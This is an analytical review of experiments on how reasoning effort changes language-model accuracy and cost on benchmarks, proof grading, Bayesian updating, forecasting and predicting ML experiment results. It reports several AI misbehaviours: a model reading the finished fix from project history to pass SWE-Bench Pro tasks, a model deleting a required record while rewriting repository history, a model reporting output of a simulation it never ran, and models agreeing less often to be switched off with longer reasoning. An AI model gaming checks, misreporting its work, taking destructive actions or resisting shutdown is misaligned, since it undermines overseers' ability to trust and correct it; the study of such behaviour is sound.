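The most direct evidence comes from an October 2026 experiment. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues gave eight recent models the same tasks and prompts at every reasoning effort they could afford to test. They ran each of 30 AIME problems ten times and each of 198 GPQA questions four times. Because of the cost, they ran each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 repairs from SWE-Bench Pro only once per setting. Of the three GPT-5.6 models they tested, luna costs the least to run and sol the most. The table gives the percentage each got right, using a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro.

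| Benchmark | Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026 | sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA | luna | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPQA | sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
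| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | luna | 40.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | sol | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

Reasoning greatly improves scores in mathematics. Sol, the stronger model, gained 41 points on AIME between no reasoning and low effort, but only three more from low to extra high, where it reached the test's ceiling. Luna kept improving at almost every level. An experiment that began at low effort would show a large gain for luna and almost none for sol, though both depend heavily on reasoning.

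The label "none" is also slightly misleading, because a model with its reasoning setting switched off can still work through a problem in its visible answer. That is presumably how Claude Sonnet 5 solved 79.7% of the AIME problems at that setting, compared with 72.3% at low effort.

#### When high effort finds the answer instead of working it out

Each task in SWE-Bench Pro asks for a repair that programmers have already made, and the original files included the project's history, which contained the finished repair. At low effort, sol read the finished repair on 15.9% of the tasks, compared with 75.0% at extra high effort. Its score on the original rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those settings. In the corrected version, Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, and sol scored 59.1% at both settings.

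With only 44 tasks, that comparison could easily miss a real gain of several points. Other models improved with more effort on the corrected version (DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 54.5% at low effort to 72.7% at its maximum), while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 56.8% to 50.0%. But at their highest setting, all eight models scored lower on the corrected tasks than on the originals. Longer reasoning helps a model find any way to satisfy the checker, including ways the test's designers never intended. Tests of research judgment based on published work can have the same problem, because the results are often online.

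#### Tasks that low effort solves and high effort fails

On Terminal-Bench, sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. The higher setting solved five tasks that the lower one had failed, but failed eight that the lower one had solved. Each of the eight models failed at its highest effort on at least one task it had solved at its lowest. Overthinking is a possible explanation, but these results don't establish it.

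Chance alone would produce many such losses. If a model solves a task 80% of the time at both settings, a single run at each will show success at low effort and failure at high effort 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues looked for this pattern in another set of software tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher effort failed. They still found losses, but at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. Better evidence of harm has to come from tests of "inverse scaling", in which accuracy falls steadily as reasoning gets longer.

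#### What the extra effort costs

The costs are easier to establish. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost, in the most extreme case, 42 times as much as the lowest. For sol, going from low to extra high multiplied the cost by about 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro. Extra reasoning couldn't have raised the score on these tasks, because Sun and colleagues selected ones that were already solved at low effort. The figures therefore measure what users pay when they can't tell beforehand that a task is easy.

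Part of the cost comes from taking more steps, because the model rereads the growing record of its work at each one. Using no reasoning can therefore cost more than using a little. On one set of easy tasks, luna cost more than four times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, averaging 21.5 steps instead of 5.4.

Sun and colleagues also asked models to choose their own effort level after reading a task. This requires a small judgment, similar to a researcher's guess about how much time a problem deserves. The models' choices did not consistently outperform random allocation of effort.

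A much simpler policy did better. It tries low effort first and retries at the highest effort only if an external check fails. This matched or beat always using the highest effort on every benchmark, partly because a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded. On the separate set of software tasks, two attempts at high effort solved more than one low and one high (79.9% against 76.8% for sol) but cost about 60% more. The policy depends on the check, so for a judgment that only an experiment can confirm, the second attempt would have to wait for the experiment.

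#### More checking by the model itself

The models used some of their extra effort to check their own work. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. On the tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 failed a task to clean up a software repository that it passed at its lower setting. The maximum-effort run did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the external test required it to preserve. The extra checks presumably shared the model's blind spot, and the same could happen if it reviewed its own experimental design.

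### Grading someone else's proof

The experiments so far had models solve problems, but Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had them grade solutions. The models graded 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems, which human experts had already graded from 0 to 7. For each one, the model read the problem, a correct reference solution and the attempted proof, then gave a grade. Grayzel counted 6 or above as a pass and measured how often the model and the human experts agreed on whether a proof passed.

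He ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 of these proofs at its default setting and again at high effort. Its reasoning grew from about 2,400 tokens per proof to about 10,400, and the cost quadrupled. Agreement with the human graders was 0.840 both times, because the ten verdicts that changed cancelled out. Its ranking of the proofs did not improve either.

Gemini's extra reasoning didn't help, even though a score above 0.84 was possible. A panel of three cheap models that passed a proof only when all three agreed averaged 0.902 on the same 200 proofs over four runs.

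GPT-OSS-120B, a much cheaper open-weight model, behaved quite differently. Its agreement with the experts rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at its highest setting, on a different sample of 200 proofs. Grayzel's counts imply that 63 of these proofs deserved to pass, so a grader that failed all 200 would have scored about 0.69. The model barely beat that at minimal effort, so most of its skill as a grader came from longer reasoning. The increase is also several times larger than the variation Grayzel saw between repeated runs of the model at its highest setting.

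The two models started from very different amounts of reasoning, so these two results don't establish that longer reasoning helps weak judges and not strong ones. Gemini's lower setting already included 2,400 tokens of reasoning, and Grayzel didn't test it with less. Gemini's curve may be flat only because its gain comes earlier, as most of sol's did on AIME. A fair comparison would start both models from almost no reasoning and use the same proofs.

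The experiment shows that longer reasoning can improve judging as well as solving, which counts against the strictest version of the idea that it helps only with producing answers. But the model judged by comparing answers with a correct solution it was given. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution does work the judge would otherwise have to do, and points to a parallel study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap models without one trailed the strongest by about ten points. His conclusions cover only grading with a reference solution, which reviewers of research proposals don't have.

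## Effort experiments on ambiguous evidence and uncertain estimates

A researcher interpreting a training run has no reference solution either. The result makes some of her explanations more likely without ruling out the others. Several effort experiments reproduce part of this situation, and their results depend heavily on which part they reproduce.

### Updating beliefs after an experiment

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes ProteinWorld, the closest imitation of laboratory work. Each artificial world has eight classes of protein and six kinds of experiment, all with invented names, so a model can't rely on what it has read about real proteins. The prompt gives each class's initial probability and the statistical rules that link classes to measurements. In each of six rounds, the model chooses an experiment, sees the result and states how likely each class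 is. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence, gives the correct probabilities at every round.

With reasoning switched off, all five open-weight models were, by the later rounds, giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. Three of the five have a reasoning mode, and switching it on almost eliminated their errors. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. With reasoning on, Google's Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout.

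In a harder version, the probabilities have no exact formula, so a researcher would estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out without a hint, but then either approximated too crudely or reported the output of a simulation it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner again.

These are large gains on a task that looks like interpreting results, but the prompt supplies the part that researchers find hardest, which is how likely each explanation was to produce each measurement. A researcher whose spam filter lowers the loss has to judge for herself how often chance would do the same. The remaining work is calculation, where Sprague and colleagues found that a chain of thought helps most. Filbry and colleagues also tested models on the game Twenty Questions, in which the model supplies the probabilities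 itself. Reasoning made the models' beliefs much more consistent there too, but the test measures only consistency, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

The experiment compares reasoning with no reasoning, so it can't show whether more reasoning would help further. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compares several effort levels on a different decision, whether to accept what one has or continue, which is similar to a researcher's choice between reporting a result and running another experiment. Medium effort led to better decisions than no reasoning on 240 cases. On 1,200 cases, there was no detectable difference between low and medium effort or between medium and high. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small differences, so most of the gain seems to come from the first few steps of reasoning.

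### Choosing between two explanations

Abductive reasoning means choosing the explanation that best fits the evidence when the evidence doesn't prove it. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested it with 160 very short stories. Each gives a beginning and an end, and the reader chooses which of two events happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to make something look like part of the act. Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. (The official answer is the phone.)

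Arthur mainly tested whether models write more on the stories that take people longer, and found that they do. As a side test, he ran GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the open-weight model that Grayzel used as a grader, at low and high effort. It answered 132 of the 160 stories correctly at low effort and 138 at high effort, a difference that chance could easily produce. But on the 52 stories that people found hardest, the number rose from 28 to 36, or from 53.8% to 69.2%. On the other 108, it already answered 104 correctly at low effort, and it answered 102 at high effort.

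The gain appeared only on hard cases, and the easy cases left almost no room for improvement. An experimenter looking only at the overall average would have concluded that effort made little difference. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model and 52 items. Some of the official answers may also be disputable. On stories that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people chose the official answer only 48.7% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Part of the gain may have come from the model working out which answer the stories' writers intended.

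The task resembles asking why a training run behaved oddly, but it gives two explanations, one of which the writers count as right. A researcher has to think of the explanations herself, and she may miss the true one. Unlike a reader of Alec's story, she can also run another experiment to tell them apart.

### Longer reasoning and misleading evidence

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. They tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ 32B.

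The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked each model to think more or less hard and gave it a budget of reasoning tokens, or used the low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's models. In the natural version, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Ranking answers to the same question controls for difficulty, since hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones. But an attempt that runs into a contradiction also takes longer and is more likely to fail, so the controlled version is better evidence that length causes the harm.

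#### Counting fruit

The simplest tasks are trivial questions surrounded by irrelevant details. In one, you have an apple and an orange, a friend gives you a riddle about a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and the question is how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 answered such questions almost perfectly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting sentences, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers in the natural version were right about 70% of the time, and its longest about 30%. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on these questions. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, o3 improved with more reasoning, while Opus 4 fell to about 80%.

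In their written reasoning, the models tried to use every number in the prompt. The simple answer often appeared partway through, but the models then went back to the riddle. They also matched questions to famous problems. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like well-known paradoxes, and o3 did better on these when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognize. A model reading a training log with 40 recorded quantities, only two of which matter, could fail by trying to use all 40 or by mistaking the log for a familiar case.

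#### Predicting students' grades

The regression task is closer to interpreting data. The model predicts a student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10 from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. Gema and colleagues took 500 students from a public dataset. Study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with grades, so they account for about 53% of the variation. Sleep and stress are plausible influences on grades, but they predict them less well in these data.

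Longer reasoning can hurt a prediction. Suppose a student studies one standard deviation more than average and sleeps one standard deviation less. For simplicity, suppose also that sleep is unrelated to both study and grades in the data. The best prediction, based on her study hours alone, is a grade 0.73 standard deviations above average. A model that reasons for longer might consider that tired students concentrate badly, and divide the weight equally between study and sleep. The two would cancel out, and the model would predict an average grade. Across all students, this model's typical error would be 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for a model that used study hours alone and 1 for predicting the average grade for everyone.

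Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions closely followed study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep, physical activity and stress, and its errors increased. Its answers without reasoning already reflected a sensible prior, and the extra reasoning gave it reasons to depart from that prior.

Longer reasoning hurt only some models. In the controlled version, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini got steadily worse, while Qwen3-32B improved and several others, including o3 and Sonnet 4, showed no clear trend. Without a set reasoning length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse. Some of the decline may therefore come from telling a model to think very hard about a question that doesn't need it.

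When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model made smaller errors, and longer reasoning no longer hurt any of the nine except o3-mini. The models looked for the students most similar to the one in question and based their predictions on them. Liu and colleagues similarly fixed the problem in the vehicle-sorting task by telling the model to match licence plates.

A model that interprets experiments usually has earlier runs to look at, so its situation is closer to the version with examples, where the harm mostly disappeared. But longer reasoning didn't help there either, and the eight models' curves were flat. This is mild evidence against the idea that longer reasoning helps once a model has relevant data. A handful of randomly chosen students may give a model too little to reason about, though, and training runs designed to separate two explanations would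 give it more.

#### How general the harm is

Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures, and accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high as reasoning got longer. Their work therefore shows that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does. Liu and colleagues had looked for this harm in tasks where deliberation makes people perform worse. But thinking longer rarely makes a person miscount two pieces of fruit, as it can with models, so human failures are an incomplete guide to where models fail.

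The remaining tasks have less to do with uncertain evidence. On logic puzzles with many clues, results were mixed when reasoning length was controlled, but when models chose their own length, most were less accurate in their longest answers than in their shortest. In the short answers, models worked through the clues in order, while in the long ones they tried every arrangement and second-guessed sound deductions. The fourth group of tasks measured models' attitudes. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, agreed to be switched off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot.

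All nine models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but studies from 2026 on other tasks report similarly mixed results. *BrainBench* (2026), which tested models on trick questions about common sense, found that extended thinking helped them work out what a speaker meant. On questions about the scope of a word or everyday physics, further thinking sometimes led models away from a correct first intuition. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, so such questions are not trivial even for newer models.

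*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people believe. When questions were ambiguous, models searched in many directions and changed answers that were already right. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the damage. Models also started from the answer options and looked for reasons to support one of them. Having them reason before matching their conclusion to an option made them harder to mislead. A researcher with a favourite hypothesis could similarly benefit from interpreting a noisy graph before comparing it with that hypothesis.

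The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual relation between reasoning length and performance as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. If so, an effort experiment with only two settings could find that longer reasoning helps or that it hurts, even with the same model and task.

### Estimating numbers from memory

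Before running an experiment, a researcher needs to estimate how large the effect could be and how uncertain that estimate is. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in language models with 400 questions about populations, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious, or what share of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The true values were calculated from survey data and other datasets, using statistics that don't appear in published sources so that a model would have to infer them. Each model gave an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

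The table shows the median error, as a percentage of the true value, for the nine reasoning models at each effort level. It also gives the percentage of questions to which the model gave no valid answer.

| Model | Error, low | Error, medium | Error, high | No answer, low | No answer, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 37.3 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 33.5 | 22.2 |
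| GPT-5-nano | 88.8 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 82.4 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.9 | not run | 20.9 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5.9 | 25.7 | 24.2 | 88.8 | 0.0 |

With all models pooled, Hobor and colleagues found no significant relation between effort and error, and concluded that the choice of model matters far more. The apparent harm from more effort in the last two rows comes from questions left unanswered at low effort. DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its low budget before answering most questions, so its 5.9% error covers only about 45 of the 400, which were probably easier than average. Gemini 3 Pro also skipped about a fifth of the questions at low effort.

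All three OpenAI models had smaller errors at each higher effort setting, a pattern not visible in the pooled result. They also answered more questions as effort rose, which should have made their task harder. GPT-5.2 improved most, almost entirely between low and medium effort. Yet GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that doesn't use extended reasoning, answered every question, with a median error of 38.7%. Much of GPT-5.2's gain may therefore reflect unusually poor performance at low effort.

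Longer reasoning did not improve the models' estimates of their own uncertainty. Their 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. The ranges got wider at higher effort but didn't contain the true value significantly more often. Hobor and colleagues could correct the ranges only by measuring how far off each model was on questions with known answers and widening its ranges to match, typically by a factor of two to five. They also cite a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which more reasoning made models more overconfident about climate questions. Overconfidence of this kind would lead a researcher to mistake a chance result for a discovery.

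Answering these questions is closer to forecasting an effect than to interpreting one, because the model has no new data to look at. The data-processing inequality therefore limits what longer reasoning can add. The flat curves of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash suggest that their quick answers already reflected most of the information the models had.

### Forecasting events

Forecasts of real events can be checked later, like predictions about a training run. But the evidence comes from news and politics, and the forecaster can't run an experiment to get more.

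*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. Models could search articles published up to the simulated date and revise their forecasts on 330 questions, which came with no list of possible answers. The score for each question is one minus the sum of the squared errors of the probabilities. A model that gives 60% to the right answer and 20% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.8. A model that declines to forecast scores zero, and one that gives 100% to a wrong answer scores −1. At maximum effort, GPT-5.5 did best, and its leading answer was right 25% of the time. Several open-weight models scored below zero, which is worse than not forecasting at all.

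Goel and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 at five levels of effort. The largest gain came from turning reasoning on, and performance levelled off beyond high effort. Part of the gain could come from better searching, since a model that reasons more may also look up more articles, and so have more knowledge as well as use it better.

Even at maximum effort, GPT-5.5 assigned a probability of at least 50% to 27.4% of its wrong final answers. Goel and colleagues also saw models treat explanations from their own notes as established facts and later make overconfident mistakes. This could happen in a long research project, where an early guess about why a run failed may stay in the notes after everyone has forgotten it was a guess.

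Instructions to reason in a particular way have had less effect than the effort setting. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts, including a request for a chain of thought, with a plain prompt. Only two made a significant difference, and both made forecasts worse. One of them told the model to use Bayesian reasoning.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, got better results by making the model carry out the calculation. Their system first derives a starting probability from a quantitative model, using code and data that it looks up. It then lists developments that the quantitative model leaves out and gives each a multiplier for the odds. For example, a multiplier of 1.5 raises a probability of 30% (odds of 3 to 7) to about 39%. On questions from the betting site Polymarket, this lowered GPT-5.4's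 average squared error from 0.134 to 0.123, where always answering 50% would give 0.25. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.127 with this structure, better than GPT-5.4 without it.

Cao and colleagues then varied GPT-5.4's reasoning effort on 90 of these questions. At low effort, the ordinary agent, which searches and then writes out its reasoning freely, made markedly worse forecasts, while the structured system's forecasts stayed fairly stable. Longer reasoning therefore seems to improve forecasts partly because the model finds a base rate and adjusts it in steps, a routine that a program can impose on a model that reasons briefly. With only 90 questions, a few surprising outcomes could account for much of the difference.

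## Effort experiments on predicting whether a research idea will work

Researchers make a forecast when they choose to run one experiment rather than another. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on forecasts of this kind at every reasoning effort the models offer. The test covers a narrow part of research judgment, since the model assesses one small change at a time, but every forecast can be compared with a measured outcome.

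### Ideas with measured results

The ideas come from eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. One competition asks for a program that identifies which horror writer wrote a passage, and others involve taxi fares, dog breeds and toxic comments. For each competition, Bansal and colleagues started from a working program that scored near the middle of the public leaderboard, so changes could raise or lower the score. A model proposed four changes to the program, wrote the code for each and ran it. It then proposed two further changes to each of the four new programs, for a total of 12 ideas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight Kimi K3 each did this for all eight competitions, producing 288 ideas. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 because a run failed or a model returned no usable prediction,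 leaving 269 for analysis.

Half of the requests were for improvements. The other half were for changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith but that would probably lower the score. The models often got the direction wrong. When asked for an improvement, Fable 5.1 raised the score 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. When asked for a change that would lower the score, Kimi K3 raised it 27% of the time and the other two did so 15% of the time.

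These three models then acted as forecasters, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. For each idea, the forecaster read the competition's description, the complete code of the current program and its score, a written description of the proposed change, and the lines of code that implement it. It then predicted the new score.

The competitions measure success on different scales, so a change of 0.01 can be large in one and trivial in another. Bansal and colleagues therefore subtracted the old score from the new one, reversed the sign where lower scores are better, and divided by σ, the standard deviation of all measured changes in that competition. They divided the predicted changes by the same σ. A change of +1σ is an improvement as large as the typical spread of measured changes.

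In one competition, entrants predict which requests for free pizza on Reddit will succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known, which raised the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54σ. A forecaster can work out that the column will help, because a request has a known giver only if somebody sent the pizza, so the column more or less reveals whether the request succeeded.

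The dog-breed competition produced an idea of the opposite kind. GPT-6 Astra, asked for a change that would lower the score, proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger in the classifier the program starts from. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ. Whether the original penalty was too weak probably depends on the photographs, which neither model had seen, so more reasoning seems unlikely to have settled it.

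### From low effort to maximum

Bansal and colleagues scored a forecaster by plotting its predicted changes against the actual ones and fitting a straight line. Their main measure is the line's R², which here equals the square of the correlation between predictions and results. The table shows R² at the lowest and highest effort, and its last two columns convert it into a more practical unit, which I derive below.

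| Model | R², low | R², max | Share of best idea's gain, low | Share of best idea's gain, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 59% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.38 | 53% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | little different | 0.18 | little different | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | little different | 0.13 | little different | 36% |

The three strongest forecasters improved with effort and the two open-weight models did not. Bansal and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for each R² from many random resamples of the ideas. The intervals at low and maximum effort overlap, but the gain can still be real because each model forecasts the same ideas at both efforts. A resample that happens to contain many predictable ideas raises both R² values, so the difference between them can be more certain than either value. Bansal and colleagues report that this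 difference is clearly above zero for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5. They make no such claim for Fable 5.1, although its R² rose by the same amount as Astra's.

They conclude that additional reasoning helps only the strongest models, as one would expect if longer reasoning improves judgment only in models that already know enough about the field. The evidence that the strongest models gain is better than the evidence that the others don't, because the study doesn't test whether the strong models gained more than the weak ones, and effort settings aren't comparable between developers. If Kimi K3 already reasons at length on its lowest setting, its curve would look flat for the same reason that Gemini's did in Grayzel's grading experiment.

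Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimates the size of large changes, because the fitted lines of predicted against actual change are too flat. When an idea changed the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. Any imperfect forecaster appears to do this when judged on the largest changes, because those are partly due to luck. A researcher who has only the forecast needs to know the average actual change for each unit of predicted change, which is R² divided by the slope of the line. This is about 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1σ, the researcher should therefore expect about 0.8σ, so the forecasts are somewhat too large.

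### What a higher R² buys

A laboratory rarely needs the exact score. It needs to pick a good idea from a pile of candidates, and Bansal and colleagues use a simple model to connect this with R². Suppose the actual gains G and the predictions P follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, and measure each in standard deviations from its own average. Among ideas with prediction p, the average actual gain is then

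E[G | P = p] = r·p.

When a model ranks n independent ideas, its top-ranked idea has an average prediction of m, where m is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.54 when n is 10). That idea's average actual gain is r·m, while the idea that is actually best has an average gain of m. The ratio of the first average gain to the second is r, or √R², regardless of the number of ideas.

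For Opus 5.5, √0.35 is 0.59 and √0.49 is 0.70, so its top-ranked idea would achieve on average 59% of the best idea's gain at low effort and 70% at maximum effort. A laboratory that runs only the top-ranked idea would therefore get about 18% more improvement from each run at maximum effort than at low effort. The corresponding figures are 15% for Fable 5.1 and 16% for GPT-6 Astra.

By the same arithmetic, Opus 5.5 does about as well at maximum effort choosing from 10 ideas as at low effort choosing from 18, because the largest of 18 draws averages 1.82. A longer list could therefore replace much of the extra reasoning if the added ideas are as good and as varied as the first ten.

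Both gains are measured relative to the average idea, which matters when most ideas lower the score. Suppose the average idea lowers the score by 1σ and a laboratory picks from 10. The best idea would then raise the score by about 0.54σ. The model's top pick would lower it by 0.09σ at low effort and raise it by 0.08σ at maximum effort. In such a field, the extra 11 points would determine whether the chosen experiment beats the current recipe on average.

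### A stronger model or a fuller prompt

Switching from an open-weight model to a leading one helps more than raising the effort. Opus 5.5 at low effort had an R² of 0.35, about twice that of GLM-5.3 at maximum effort. This switch adds 17 points in the practical unit. Among the leading models, effort matters about as much as the choice of model. Opus 5.5 at low effort does worse than both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at maximum effort.

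Bansal and colleagues also varied what the forecaster could read, with effort fixed at maximum. One version gave the idea without its code, and another added a description of the competition's data and the first 20 rows. Removing the code made the three strongest forecasters worse, and adding the data helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the error bars. The only one clearly larger than the noise was Opus 5.5's total improvement from the idea alone to the fullest prompt. The weak models gained little from more information or more reasoning, which suggests that they lacked the ability to use either.

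### Noise, scale and the missing ceiling

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so chance may account for part of every measured change. They acknowledge that they don't know what R² perfect knowledge would give. If it would give 0.6, Opus 5.5 is already close to the limit, but if it would give 0.95, the model is only about halfway there.

In a side experiment on a separate set of 66 ideas, Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 each implemented every idea. The two versions scored within 0.25σ of each other on 58 ideas, including 25 with identical scores. This suggests little noise, but the agreement may understate it because at least some of the programs fix their random seeds. Two versions with the same seed can match exactly even if a different seed would change their scores.

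The results also differ between competitions. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a tabular competition to 0.02 on leaf classification. Most ideas changed the score very little, so a few large outcomes account for much of the variation. The pizza column, at 2.75σ, contributes as much squared variation as seven or eight ideas that moved the score by 1σ. Some of the gain from effort may come from noticing a handful of such cases.

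The mixture of ideas probably also inflates the forecasters' scores. Half of the ideas came from a request for changes that would hurt performance, and a model can get part of its R² by recognizing those. A researcher choosing among ideas that all sound promising would find prediction harder. The competitions are also small, since the researchers stopped any run after 15 minutes. At that scale, a long deliberation could cost more than running the idea, and the forecasts would be worthwhile only if the same skill carried over to experiments that take days.

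### Choosing the better of two programs

An earlier test used many more comparisons but only two amounts of reasoning. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 Kaggle competitions. They paired programs from the same competition and left out ambiguous pairs, which gave 18,438 pairs. For each pair, a model read both programs and a report on the data, then chose the program it expected to score better on the competition's hidden test. DeepSeek-V3.2 with its thinking mode on was right 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 was right 58.8% of the time. Always choosing the more complicated program would have been right 50.8% of the time.

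Zheng and colleagues compared thinking mode with direct answers on a subset of 2,292 pairs. Accuracy was 61.3% with thinking and 55.9% without. They did not test intermediate amounts of thinking, so a model at low effort might already get most of the 5.4-point gain.

Zheng and colleagues provide the reference point that Bansal and colleagues lack. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores (scores on a part of the training data that the program sets aside) identifies the winner on the hidden test only 72.2% of the time. The model got about a quarter of the way from guessing to that figure without thinking, and about halfway with thinking. A forecaster could in principle exceed 72.2%, which Zheng and colleagues treat as a ceiling on prediction, by recognizing when a program will overfit (learn quirks of its training data that don't recur).

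The report on the data mattered almost as much as the thinking. GPT-5.1 wrote code to compute statistics, a person checked that the code had run properly, and GPT-5.1 turned the output into prose. One report included a warning that only 8.5% of cases were positive, so plain accuracy would be a poor measure. The model's accuracy was 56.7% without any description of the data and 56.8% when the programs were paired with a description of unrelated data, so the benefit came from the report's information about the task in question. In the Qwen family of models, accuracy levelled off beyond 30 billion parameters.

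Even with thinking and the report, the model had difficulty choosing from longer lists. Given five programs, it identified the best one 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Longer reasoning against a record of past experiments

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model predict the results of experiments on language models, and varied both its reasoning effort and the knowledge available to it. The 2,653 experiments cover nine settings, from training small language models to speeding up trained ones, and used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The model reads a description of the setting and a proposed change, then predicts how much the change will improve the score. Wang and colleagues compared the predicted and actual order of the changes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and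 about 0 for unrelated ones.

The effort experiments covered one setting, the training of a language model with about 100 million parameters, and one forecaster, Claude Opus 5, which predicted the results of 160 changes. Without records of earlier experiments, its rank correlation was 0.609 at low effort and 0.648 at maximum effort. With records of 320 other experiments in the same setting, its rank correlation was 0.892 at low effort. In the main experiments, it was 0.90 with the same records and high effort.

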